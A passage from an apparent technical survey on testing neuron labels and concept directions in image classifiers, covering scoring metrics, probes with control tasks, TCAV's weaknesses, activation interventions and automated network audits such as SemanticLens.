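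Most of the other failures happen because concepts are rare. If a unit matches its concept perfectly and the concept appears in a fraction γ of the pictures, deleting half the labels makes them wrong on γ/2 of the pictures. Accuracy (the share of pictures on which unit and label agree) then falls from 1 to 1 − γ/2. Doubling the labels lowers it to 1 − γ. An ImageNet class makes up one picture in 1,000, so these falls are 0.0005 and 0.001, which are too small to notice. IoU falls to one half in both checks, whatever γ is, because it excludes the pictures where the concept is absent and the unit is inactive. Like accuracy, AUC barely changes when the labels double, because nearly all the pictures on which the unit is inactive still have a label of 0. On a bird dataset in which every concept appeared in at least 5% of pictures, more of the scores passed.

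A good scoring method can also fail if the pictures are badly chosen. To save on labelling, some studies compute correlation on a sample in which half the pictures are those that activate the unit most. With that sampling, correlation fell for only 60% of units in the extra-labels check. Such a sample includes too few pictures on which the unit is inactive, so it can miss that a label is too broad.

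### Units with known functions

A score can pass both checks and still be poor, so Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the scores on units whose correct label is known. For example, each neuron in the last layer of an ImageNet classifier is trained to respond to one class. They scored every unit against every candidate label and measured how consistently each score ranked the correct pairs above the incorrect ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and about 0 is a random one. The middle columns of the table give the share of real units for which each score fell in the two checks, and the last column gives the ranking measure averaged over ten settings.

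| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Known functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.72 |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.87 |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |

Recall's performance depended heavily on the candidate labels, which its average doesn't show. When the candidates were the 1,000 ImageNet classes, recall ranked them almost perfectly, scoring 0.999. After Oikarinen and colleagues added 400 broader categories and corresponding units, recall's score fell to 0.08, while correlation's fell only to 0.94. So recall works when all the candidate labels are about equally specific, which testers can seldom assume.

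Cosine similarity is sensitive to a unit's average activation, a flaw that the table doesn't show. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in a concept bottleneck model, cosine similarity went from the best of all the scores to nearly useless, because units with a high average activation came to resemble concepts that are almost always present. The other scores didn't change. A constant shift doesn't matter to the network, since the next layer can cancel it, so correlation is the better default. Correlation also doesn't require a cut-off. The ranking could be somewhat different for hidden neurons, though, because training doesn't push them to match named concepts as it does last-layer neurons.

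### What human raters find

Correlation requires labels for pictures that don't activate the unit as well as those that do. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimated that testing one label for one neuron on all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, with three human raters per picture, would cost about $600.

Rater errors are another problem. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, were wrong about 13% of the time. If 50 of the 50,000 pictures show a lizard, such a rater would correctly mark about 43 of them and wrongly mark about 6,500 others. Nearly all the pictures marked as lizards would then be errors, so even a perfect lizard neuron would correlate very weakly with the labels.

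Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the number of labels needed from raters in two ways. First, they used SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text fits a picture, to choose which pictures to show. They sampled a picture more often if the neuron's activation and SigLIP's estimate were both far from their averages. To compensate, a picture ten times as likely to be sampled counted a tenth as much, which kept the estimated match between neuron and label centred on the right value. This cut the number of labels needed by a factor of about 30. Second, they combined the raters' answers with SigLIP's estimate using Bayes' rule, so that one "yes" about a picture that almost certainly has no lizard counts for little. This reduced the number by another factor of about five. With both changes, testing one label for one neuron cost $0.72, with 90 pictures and two raters.

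They used this to compare five labelling methods on 100 neurons in each of two ImageNet classifiers. The best method, which chooses the label that best predicts the whole range of a neuron's activations, averaged a correlation of only 0.19. CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.16, and two methods that use language models to write descriptions averaged about 0.12. The best method learns from SigLIP's labels, so using SigLIP to correct the raters might have favoured it, but it also came first without that correction.

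A correlation of 0.19 means the label accounts for about 4% of the variation in the neuron's activations. Rater error explains part of the shortfall, since scores were somewhat higher when SigLIP supplied all the labels. Allowing only one concept per neuron also lowers the score. With SigLIP's labels, weighted combinations such as "2.7 × dog + 1.5 × cat" reached an average correlation of 0.35 in one classifier. Even so, a typical label from these methods describes only a small part of what a hidden neuron does.

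### Testing labels on generated pictures

A tester can generate pictures of a concept instead of labelling existing ones. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose labels for a neuron from the 20 probing pictures that activate it most, then have an image generator make many pictures of each label. The *activation rate* is the share of these generated pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the probing pictures do. For one neuron in ResNet-18, the top probing pictures suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 26% for the beards and 98% for the coats, so they rejected the first label and kept the second.

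On ResNet-50, their labels had an average activation rate of 86%, against 58% for CLIP-Dissect. The comparison favors their method because they discard every label that scores below the initial average, then average the rest. Without this verification step, the average was 73%. Both of their figures exclude neurons that did not respond clearly more to some pictures than to others.

The activation rate is essentially Oikarinen and colleagues' precision, measured on generated pictures instead of labelled ones, so it also fails to detect labels that are too narrow. If a generator produces pictures of dogs, the pet unit will fire on all of them, and "dog" will score as well as "pet". "Animal" will score lower, because some of the pictures will show bears and flamingos. Similarly, the 98% for "curly dense coat" doesn't show whether the neuron also responds to straight coats, or to dogs in general.

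Some tests compare the generated pictures with ordinary dataset pictures, but this doesn't remove the weakness. Researchers usually label every dataset picture 0, although some contain the concept, so some positive labels are missing from the start, as Oikarinen and colleagues point out. Researchers therefore tend to choose scores that missing labels hardly affect, but these scores can't detect a label that is too narrow.

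These criticisms don't contradict Ji and colleagues' result. A low activation rate is a good reason to doubt a label, but a high one shows only that the concept is enough to activate the unit. To find out whether the unit also responds to other things, the tester has to look at real pictures that activate it and count the share that contain the concept. The harmonic mean of this share and the activation rate is an F1 score, which penalises both kinds of error. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend combining measures in this way, and cite work by Huang and colleagues that did so for neurons in language models. They also suggest having a separate model label all the pictures, generated and real, so that the tester can compute the correlation between the labels and the unit's activations.

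The generated pictures have to affect the network much as real ones do. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) describes a "cross walk" neuron that failed to respond to some web pictures of crosswalks, most of them computer-generated. Ji and colleagues also tried a classifier trained on satellite images, which differed visibly from the generator's pictures in texture and viewpoint. The generated pictures had an average activation rate of 75% for this classifier, compared with 84% for a classifier of everyday scenes. A low rate can therefore mean that the label is wrong or that the generated pictures are unconvincing. Before rejecting a label, it's worth trying real photographs of the concept, even if only a few are available.

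### A neuron for snowy mountains

*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* is a good example of how one impressive number can mislead. In it, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) trained Inception V3 on ten kinds of scene and tried to label 64 neurons in a late layer. For each neuron, they collected the pictures that produced at least 80% of its maximum activation and those that produced at most 20%. They then used concept induction, in which a program searches a hierarchy of concepts drawn from Wikipedia for a description that fits the first set and not the second.

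To test each label, they searched for it on Google Images and confirmed it if the neuron fired on at least 80% of the results. They confirmed labels for 32 of the 64 neurons. One of these neurons, labeled "snowy mountain", fired on 95% of the snowy-mountain pictures, but also on about 53% of the pictures found with other labels.

This is worse when snowy mountains are rare. If they appear in one picture in 100, then out of 10,000 pictures the neuron would fire on 95 of the 100 with snowy mountains and on about 5,200 of the other 9,900. Fewer than 2% of the pictures that activate it would show a snowy mountain. Some of the pictures counted as "other" may well contain one, since another neuron's label was "snow, mountain", but that is one label among more than twenty, so it can't account for half the pictures.

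Sen Sarma and colleagues also used the Mann–Whitney U test to check whether a neuron's activations tended to be higher on pictures with its label than on other pictures. The difference was significant for 29 of the 32 neurons. A significant difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the neuron can still be a poor detector. A neuron labeled "field" passed the test easily, although it fired on 75% of the pictures without that label.

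The strength of the activation is more informative than whether the neuron fires at all. The snowy-mountain neuron's median activation was 5.99 on the test pictures of snowy mountains and 0.23 on the others. These medians suggest that any activation above zero counted as firing, so a higher cut-off would probably remove many of the false alarms. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) measured this effect for a similar network. Its neuron for "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a road, was active on 85% of the web pictures without one. This fell to 20% with a cut-off at 40% of the neuron's maximum activation, and to 3% with a cut-off at 60%. A higher cut-off also misses more real examples, so the tester should recompute both rates for each cut-off.

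Requiring several neurons to fire together can also reduce false positives. Three neurons that responded to skyscrapers each fired on between 52% and 70% of the pictures without one. All three fired on only 29% of those pictures, but on 95% of the pictures with skyscrapers.

Dalal and colleagues misinterpret these rates. Their "buffet" neuron exceeded 20% of its maximum on about 12% of pictures without a buffet, and they conclude that a detection at this level is wrong at most about 12% of the time. They confuse the false-alarm rate, which is the share of pictures without a buffet that set off the neuron, with the share of detections that are false. If one picture in 100 shows a buffet, then 10,000 pictures produce about 1,200 false detections and at most 100 true ones, so more than 90% of detections are wrong. The false-alarm rate also depends on the pictures, and was 26% for the same neuron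 and cut-off on ADE20K, a collection of labelled scenes.

False positives can show what a unit responds to beyond its labeled concept. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023), the false positives for a "cross walk" neuron came from image searches for "central reservation", "road and car" and "fire hydrant". These are all street scenes, so "street" may be a better label, and the tester can score it against the same activations.

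### Statistical guarantees for labels

A probing dataset is a sample of the images a network might receive, so a label could score well on it by luck. The risk grows with the number of candidate labels, because the tester keeps the highest score out of perhaps thousands. Yan and colleagues bound this error using the same theory that bounds how far a classifier's accuracy on its training data can exceed its accuracy on new data.

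They assume that the list of candidate labels is finite and that the probing pictures are independent random draws from the population of interest. For accuracy, let *n* be the number of pictures and *M* the number of candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's measured accuracy is then within

√( ln(2*M*/δ) / (2*n*) )

of its true accuracy. The proof first limits the chance of a larger error to δ/*M* for any single label. Since there are *M* labels, the chance that at least one of them has a larger error is at most δ.

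With 10,000 pictures, 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.023. The label that ranks first on the probing dataset can be worse than the truly best candidate by at most twice the margin, or 0.046. Increasing the number of candidates to 20,000 would raise the margin only to 0.026. Halving the margin requires four times as many pictures.

For IoU, *n* counts only the pictures on which the unit is active or the concept is present. With 500 such pictures, the margin is 0.10. For the chance that a picture with the concept activates the unit more than one without it (a version of AUC), *n* is roughly the number of pictures with the concept if the concept is rare. With only ten such pictures, the margin is 0.73, which is too wide to be useful for a score between 0 and 1.

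IoU is a better choice than accuracy, even though accuracy converged fastest in Yan and colleagues' simulations as well. Almost every picture lacks a rare concept and leaves the unit inactive, so the label and the unit usually agree. That agreement keeps accuracy stable, but it also hides bad labels. If a concept appears in one picture in 1,000, labeling twice as many pictures as containing it lowers a perfect unit's accuracy by 0.001, far less than the margin of 0.023. IoU requires enough relevant pictures, about 530 for a margin of 0.1 with 1,000 candidates.

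The guarantee covers the score computed from the given concept labels. It doesn't cover pictures from a different source or errors in the labels, and the best candidate on the list may still describe the unit poorly.

Yan and colleagues also measure how much the chosen label depends on the particular probing pictures. They use the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate uncertainty. The tester draws a new dataset of the same size from the original one, allowing pictures to repeat, and runs the labelling method on it. After 100 such runs, the tester builds a set of plausible labels, adding the most frequently chosen first, until together they account for 95 of the runs. The runs can share the slowest computations, so for CLIP-Dissect 100 of them added only about 30% to the running time.

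In ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect gave a unit its most frequent label in 67% of runs on average, and about three labels covered 90% of runs. For Network Dissection, the figures were 79% and about two labels. A single run of either method would often produce a label that would change with a slightly different set of pictures.

Yan and colleagues derive a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the correct label. They assume that the correct label is among the candidates and that its true score exceeds every other candidate's by at least a fixed gap. The larger the gap and the probing dataset, the less likely a run is to choose a wrong label. If the set includes the labels chosen in 95 of 100 runs, it can lack the correct label only if that label was chosen in five runs or fewer. If the runs are independent, this is extremely unlikely even when each run has only a 50% chance of choosing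 correctly.

But the runs aren't independent, because they all resample the same pictures. Yan and colleagues warn that a chest X-ray neuron thought to represent lung opacity might actually respond to hospital-specific markings. If the markings and the opacity always appear together in the probing dataset, they will appear together in every resample. "Lung opacity" could then be the top label in all 100 runs and still be wrong. The assumed gap would also be absent, since both labels would fit the data equally well. In practice, the set shows how sensitive a label is to the choice of pictures within one dataset, and its stated probability of containing the right label is too high.

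Results for ViT-B/16, an image classifier with a different design, also suggest that a stable label may be a poor one. Network Dissection gave a neuron the same label in 91% of runs on average, compared with 51% for CLIP-Dissect. But when Oikarinen and colleagues used SigLIP to score labels for late neurons in a ViT-B/16, the average correlation was 0.03 for Network Dissection's labels and 0.18 for CLIP-Dissect's. The comparison is rough, because the two studies adapted Network Dissection to this classifier in different ways and may not have examined the same neurons. Network Dissection's labels probably scored low partly because its list of concepts lacks the animal species that late neurons in ImageNet classifiers often respond to, and resampling the pictures can't reveal that the right label is missing from the list.

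## Testing whether a concept is separate, stable and used

A unit can match its concept perfectly without affecting the network's output. Suppose a network scores pictures of skin lesions for melanoma, and one of its layers has two neurons. Neuron 1 outputs 1 if the picture contains a band-aid and 0 if it doesn't, and neuron 2 outputs a number *e* for how ragged the lesion's edge is. The band-aid concept lies along the direction (1, 0). If the melanoma score is neuron 2's activation, it depends only on the direction (0, 1). A *probe*, a classifier trained to predict a concept label from activations, would detect band-aids without error. But adding a band-aid moves the activations from (0, *e*) to (1, *e*) and leaves the melanoma score at *e*.

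Real classifiers also carry information that they don't use. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) pasted an artificial microscope lens into some of the melanoma pictures in ISIC2019 and trained VGG16 classifiers on the results. One classifier never saw the lens in training, so it can't have learned to rely on the lens. They audited this classifier with test sets in which the lens was increasingly correlated with melanoma. The importance that a linear probe assigned to the lens rose with that correlation, to as much as 12% of the total for 18 concepts and classes. Scores based on concept directions also stayed high, even for patterns.

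Their own method, ICON, splits the variation in a layer's activations into shares for each concept, for the classes, and for whatever remains unexplained. Variation that two concepts could both explain is assigned to the stronger one. In the clean classifier, the early layers encoded the lens, but its share fell below 1% in the last two layers. In a classifier trained with the lens in 40% of melanoma pictures, the share stayed large through to the output. Following a concept through the layers gives a useful first indication of whether the network uses it. The evidence is correlational, however, and the assignment rule could hide a weaker concept that the network also relies on.

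### Controls for probes

High probe accuracy doesn't always show that a network encodes a concept, because a flexible probe can learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed this with probes that predicted each word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language network. They also gave every word a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this *control task* only by memorising each word's tag. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

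A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on a control task with arbitrary tags, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Because this probe could learn arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, its accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 neurons raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy on the real task.

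Selectivity is a better guide than accuracy alone, but it is an imperfect measure of how much a probe can memorise. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb but its random tag never changes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the probed network had random weights, so control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe.

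The most informative control preserves the suspected shortcut and breaks every other link between inputs and labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* used probes to separate successful from failed internal states in two language models. Success rates differed by position in the text, so the probes could have relied on position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the result. The real probes' AUC exceeded that of the controls by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other. A tester can apply the same control to a band-aid probe by shuffling the band-aid labels within each diagnosis. A probe that only recognises benign lesions will then do equally well on the real and shuffled labels.

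### Testing with concept activation vectors

Passing a control shows that the network encodes the concept. To find out whether the output depends on it, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). The tester picks a layer, a concept direction **v** and a class, such as "zebra". Let **a** be a picture's activation vector in that layer, and let *h*(**a**) be the class score that the rest of the network computes from it. The picture's *concept sensitivity* is the directional derivative

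*S* = lim (ε → 0) [*h*(**a** + ε**v**) − *h*(**a**)] / ε = ∇*h*(**a**) · **v**.

This is the rate at which the class score rises as the activations move along **v**. The gradient ∇*h*(**a**) lists how fast the score changes with each neuron's activation, and one backward pass computes it. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's pictures for which *S* is positive. If 90 of 100 zebra pictures have a positive sensitivity to stripes, the score is 0.9.

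Any two sets of pictures yield a direction, including two random sets, so the score needs a baseline. Kim and colleagues refit the direction many times, typically 500, with different random negatives, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, "dotted" got a high score for zebras, and this test correctly rejected it. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the scores with those of directions fitted to separate one random set from another. This is safer, because the random average is often close to 0.5 but doesn't have to be.

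Kim and colleagues tested TCAV in a case where they roughly knew the answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then used each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to measure how much it relied on the picture itself. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and TCAV agreed. For cucumbers, reliance on the picture grew as the captions became less reliable, and the picture's TCAV score rose too. This is encouraging, but most concepts are far harder to separate from one another than captions are from cucumbers.

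### Why a negligible effect can score 1

The TCAV score is the fraction of pictures with a positive sensitivity, regardless of its size. In the two-neuron example, the gradient of the melanoma score is (0, 1) for every picture. Its dot product with the band-aid direction (1, 0) is 0, so the TCAV score is 0. A concept that strongly lowered the melanoma score in every picture would also score 0.

Suppose the fitted direction is slightly off, at (1, 0.001). The sensitivity is then 0.001 for every picture, and because it is always positive, the score is 1. At (1, −0.001), the score would be 0. If the error changes sign from one fit to the next, the scores average about 0.5 and the t-test rejects the concept. But if pictures with band-aids have slightly more ragged lesions, the error will tend to be positive in every fit, and a concept with no effect will pass with the highest possible score.

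The example also shows why TCAV is unsuitable for layers with no nonlinear function after them. Nicolson and colleagues point out that the gradient there is the same for every picture, so each direction scores exactly 0 or 1.

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) shows that the variance of the sensitivity shrinks in proportion to 1/*N* for *N* random examples, but the variance of the TCAV score may not shrink if the true sensitivity is zero. The score counts how many pictures have a positive sensitivity, and even a tiny error can make a zero sensitivity positive or negative. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, therefore replace this count with a smooth one. They estimate τ, the standard deviation of the sensitivity *S* across possible fits of the direction, and average Φ(*S*/τ) over the pictures, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A sensitivity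 of zero then counts as 0.5. Under their assumptions, each picture's value is the probability that the concept's effect on it is positive.

This makes the score more stable, but it doesn't measure how large the sensitivity is. With enough examples τ becomes tiny, and even a sensitivity of 0.001 gives a value close to 1. A tester can measure the size by leaving the pattern at its full length, which is the difference between the class averages. *S* is then roughly the change in the class score from adding a typical amount of the concept. The tester can compare this change with the usual gap between the scores of competing classes.

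Measured sensitivity also depends on whether the concept direction is a filter or a pattern. Pahde and colleagues built a two-neuron case in which the class score is *a*₁ − *a*₂ and the concept lies along (1, 1), so the concept has no effect on the score. The pattern gave a sensitivity of zero at every distractor angle, but the filter's sensitivity changed with the angle. A strong distractor along (0, 1) turns the filter towards (1, 0), which makes the concept appear to raise the score, while one along (1, 0) turns the filter towards (0, 1), which makes the concept appear to lower it.

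### Three tests of a concept direction

Even a large and statistically significant sensitivity is misleading if the direction doesn't represent the concept it is named after. Nicolson and colleagues studied three ways this happens. To have examples with known answers, they generated a dataset called Elements. Each picture contains four objects that vary in colour, shape, texture, brightness, size and position. The classes are combinations such as "striped triangles", so a network has to use the right concepts to be accurate. Their small convolutional network reached 99.98% accuracy on new pictures. They also tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

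**Consistency across layers.** Let *f* be the part of the network that turns layer 1's activations into layer 2's. Directions **v**₁ and **v**₂ are consistent if *f*(**a** + **v**₁) = *f*(**a**) + **v**₂ for every input, where **a** is the input's layer 1 activations. Adding **v**₁ in layer 1 then has the same effect on the rest of the network as adding **v**₂ in layer 2. Nicolson and colleagues prove that this requires *f* to be a linear function plus one that repeats with period **v**₁, which is very unlikely in a trained network. For example, subtracting 2 from a ReLU's input lowers its output by 2 if the input was 3, but only by 1 if the input was 1, so no fixed step after the ReLU matches both changes.

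Directions for the same concept in different layers therefore test somewhat different things. In Elements, the "cross" direction appeared to raise the score of one class in one layer and lower it in the next, although linear classifiers recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy in both. In the ResNet-50, stripes appeared to matter for tigers and leopards in a late layer but not in earlier ones. To measure how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues computed

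consistency = |2 × (share of layers with a score above the random average − 0.5)|.

The agreement score is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for ImageNet, but 23% of Elements cases and 14% of ImageNet cases scored 0.5 or less. With eight layers, a score of 0.5 is a 6–2 split. Outright contradiction between layers is therefore uncommon, but still too frequent for a tester to rely on a single layer.

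To check a concept's stability, a tester can fit its direction in several layers and report all the results. *GCAV* (2025) also found that scores varied widely across GoogLeNet's layers, and proposed a global direction for each concept that gives much steadier scores. These are easier to interpret, but a tester should still look at each layer's score, since differences between layers may be real.

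Nicolson and colleagues tested for entanglement between concepts by training networks on three versions of the Elements dataset. In the first, colours and shapes were independent. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, all triangles were red and nothing else was. The cosine similarity between the "red" and "triangle" directions rose with each version, and in the third it was nearly as high as between repeated fits of a single concept.

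In the version where only triangles could be red, "red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour is irrelevant to that class. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that it used red. Perfect accuracy doesn't completely rule out a small contribution from colour. Recolouring the triangles and measuring the class score would be a more direct test.

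The tester computes the cosine similarities between related concepts and compares them with what they expect. In ImageNet, for example, "sidewalk" was close to "hedge" because many hedge pictures also showed a path or road. In Elements, the directions for red, green and blue had negative similarities to one another, so moving along "red" also meant moving away from green and blue.

A direction meant to represent "stripes" can instead represent "stripes on the left" if it has a separate entry for each channel at each place in the image. To check this, the tester can compute the length of the direction's entries at each place and plot these *spatial norms* as a map. A flat map suggests that position doesn't matter. Nicolson and colleagues got flat maps for ordinary examples after averaging 30 fits, although maps from single fits were patchy. When they used examples with stripes only on one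 side, the norms were larger on that side.

Directions that depend on position can also be useful. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the direction for "stripes on the left" scored high, while the one for "stripes on the right" often did no better than random directions. The network was therefore sensitive to position, as that class requires. If position should be irrelevant, the remedy is to flip or move the example pictures at random and refit the direction.

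Nicolson and colleagues applied all three checks to a melanoma classifier. With random negatives, the concept classifiers for medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate. Using negatives that experts had labelled as lacking the concept raised this to 60–75%. The resulting TCAV scores were mostly consistent across layers and medically plausible. But the directions for "regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures" were more similar to each other than to any other concept, although they should have been opposites. Nicolson and colleagues blame the shared negatives and conclude that the scores can't be interpreted. Both directions probably partly represent the presence of vascular structures. If so, it would be better to train a classifier to separate "irregular" from "regular" directly. Rulers appeared to raise the melanoma score in one layer and lower it in another, even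 though the concept classifiers were almost equally accurate in both.

### Changing the concept and measuring the output

A derivative describes only the effect of an infinitely small change. It can be zero where a larger change would affect the output, for example when a ReLU is switched off. An *intervention* makes the full change and measures the effect on the output.

The most direct way to test whether a network uses a concept is to change the input. Pahde and colleagues trained an EfficientNet-B0 with timestamps on some of the melanoma pictures. It was 87% accurate on test pictures without timestamps and 55% accurate when every picture had one. The timestamps were the only difference, so this is strong evidence that the network uses them. It doesn't show where in the network this happens or whether a particular direction is responsible.

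Changing the activations tests the direction itself. The tester can add a multiple of the pattern, remove the concept, or swap its value with that of another input. For a swap, let **h** be the filter that reads the concept and **p** the pattern, scaled so that **h**·**p** = 1. The edited activations are

**a**′ = **a**(target) + [**h**·(**a**(source) − **a**(target))] **p**.

The target then has the source's reading for the concept and is otherwise unchanged. In the two-neuron example, swapping along (1, 0) from a picture with activations (1, *e*₂) into one with (0, *e*₁) gives (1, *e*₁). The melanoma score is still *e*₁, so the band-aid has no effect on it. Swapping along (0, 1) changes the score to *e*₂, which confirms that the procedure can detect an effect when there is one.

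The tester should repeat each edit with random directions of the same length, since a large enough push in almost any direction can disturb a network. An advantage of swaps is that they take the amount of the concept from a real input. With additions, the tester has to choose the amount, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments that multiplied a feature's value by up to 15.

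### When edited activations are unnatural

Even swaps can produce activations that no real input would, as Grant and colleagues show with a simple proof. Suppose a class's activations fill a circle of radius *r* around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (*r*, 0) and the second from (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is outside the circle because it is *r*√2 from the centre. Swapping single coordinates can produce a point outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. Grant and colleagues also found that three common kinds of edit to language models produce activations outside the natural region in practice.

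Some departures are harmless because they have no effect on later layers. If a weight matrix *W* maps the change **d** to zero, then *W*(**a** + **d**) = *W***a** and the next layer receives the same values as before. Other departures activate neurons that are normally inactive. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(*a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1.5*r*). Inside the circle, *a*₁ + *a*₂ never exceeds about 1.41*r*, so the neuron outputs zero on every real input. At (*r*, *r*) the sum is 2*r*, and the neuron outputs 0.5*r*. If this pushes the network's output towards the expected answer, the edit appears to confirm that the network uses the concept, even though the effect comes from a neuron that real inputs never activate.

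Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how well a tester could notice when an edit succeeds only because of a hidden pathway. They planted pathways in four language models that were inactive on all the test prompts, then ran about 1.4 million edits. They switched the pathways off to find which successful edits had depended on them. The obvious check, measuring the distance between the edited activations and the nearest natural ones, failed to pick out these false successes. On a task about "he" and "she", its AUC was 0.21 to 0.46, where guessing gives 0.5.

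A check further along the network worked better. Liu and Chen reran each edit while keeping every later neuron within its range on natural inputs that lead to the same output, then measured how much of the effect disappeared. The AUC was 0.82 or higher when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. When only the combination of activations was unusual, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models, and a refinement helped in only some cases.

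Researchers have disagreed about how often this happens in ordinary networks. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on later neurons outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, they searched for directions that changed the answer, excluding those that normally carry the information. About 30% of the successful directions on a grammar task relied on later neurons outside their natural range. These figures may be too low because they don't count pathways that keep every neuron within its range.

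The objection is therefore a reason for care, but only a weak reason to dismiss interventions altogether. It applies most to directions that a search has optimised to change the output, since Liu and Chen found that such searches readily exploit hidden pathways. Fitting a pattern only to concept labels does not directly favour those pathways. Keeping changes to a realistic size and swapping activations between similar inputs also reduces the risk. The best safeguard is to change the concept in the input as well, because if both kinds of edit have the same effect, it is hard to explain that effect as an artefact of either one.

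### From results to flaws

No single test identifies a flaw, but the combination of results usually narrows it down.

| Pattern of results | Likely flaw | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Probe barely beats its control | No good evidence that this layer encodes the concept | Rematch the examples and try other layers |
| Probe beats its control, but neither input edits nor activation edits change the output | Encoded but unused | Test with larger changes and on more classes |
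| TCAV score near 1, but a realistic amount of the concept barely changes the output | Used negligibly, or an error in the direction | Report the size of the effect and refit with a pattern |
| Both kinds of edit change the output, and the direction overlaps strongly with another concept's | Used but entangled | Refit on examples in which the two concepts occur separately |
| High TCAV score that disappears once the examples are matched on a second concept | The direction tracks a stand-in | Test the second concept instead |
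| Clear effect in one layer, none or the opposite in others | Stable only at one layer | Compare with the effect of changing the input |
| Effect only when the concept is in one part of the image | Dependent on position | Flip or move the examples, unless the task depends on position |
| Input edits change the output, but activation edits don't | The direction misses the part that the network uses, or other units carry the same information | Refit in other layers and edit several units together |
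| Activation edits change the output, but input edits don't | Unnatural activations, or a direction that includes something else | Use smaller edits or swaps, and hold later neurons within their natural range |
| Every test shows a separate, stable and used concept that should be irrelevant to the task | Encoded well but used wrongly | Repair the network's use of the concept |

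## Searching a whole network for unintended concepts

The tests in the previous sections all start from a concept someone has thought of and examine only the units that match it. Checking a melanoma classifier for band-aids, for example, does not show whether it also relies on rulers. The last feature layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons, so a tester with a few dozen concepts in mind may never look at most of the neurons.

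Researchers can search the rest automatically in two ways. They can compare every neuron with a written list of concepts that the network should and shouldn't use, or, without a list, look for neurons and predictions that differ from the others.

Most of these methods use relevance scores to filter out neurons that don't matter for the class being studied. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a common way to compute these scores. It starts with the class score and works backwards, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed it, roughly in proportion to what each supplied. If a neuron with relevance 6 received 2 from one neuron and 1 from another, those neurons get relevance 4 and 2. The scores are only an estimate of what the network uses, so anything the search finds still needs to be tested with an intervention.

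### Comparing every neuron with a list

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model such as CLIP to judge what each neuron responds to. CLIP turns pictures and texts into vectors in a shared space, where a picture and a fitting caption have similar vectors. SemanticLens has four steps.

1. For each neuron *k*, collect the pictures that activate it most (usually 30), and crop each one to the part that the neuron responded to.
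2. Turn each crop *x*ᵢ into a vector *F*(*x*ᵢ) with the vision-language model, and average the *m* vectors: **e**ₖ = (1/*m*) Σ *F*(*x*ᵢ). Averaging weakens background details that appear in only a few crops.
3. Turn each text on the lists of valid and spurious concepts into a vector **t**, and compare it with **e**ₖ.
4. Compute how relevant the neuron is to the class under audit.

The comparison in step 3 uses cosine similarity. Any picture has some similarity to any text, so Dreyer and colleagues subtract the neuron's similarity to **t**₀, the vector of a prompt with no concept filled in, such as "an image of". The neuron's two alignment scores are

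valid(*k*) = max over valid **t** of [cos(**t**, **e**ₖ) − cos(**t**₀, **e**ₖ)],

spurious(*k*) = max over spurious **t** of [cos(**t**, **e**ₖ) − cos(**t**₀, **e**ₖ)].

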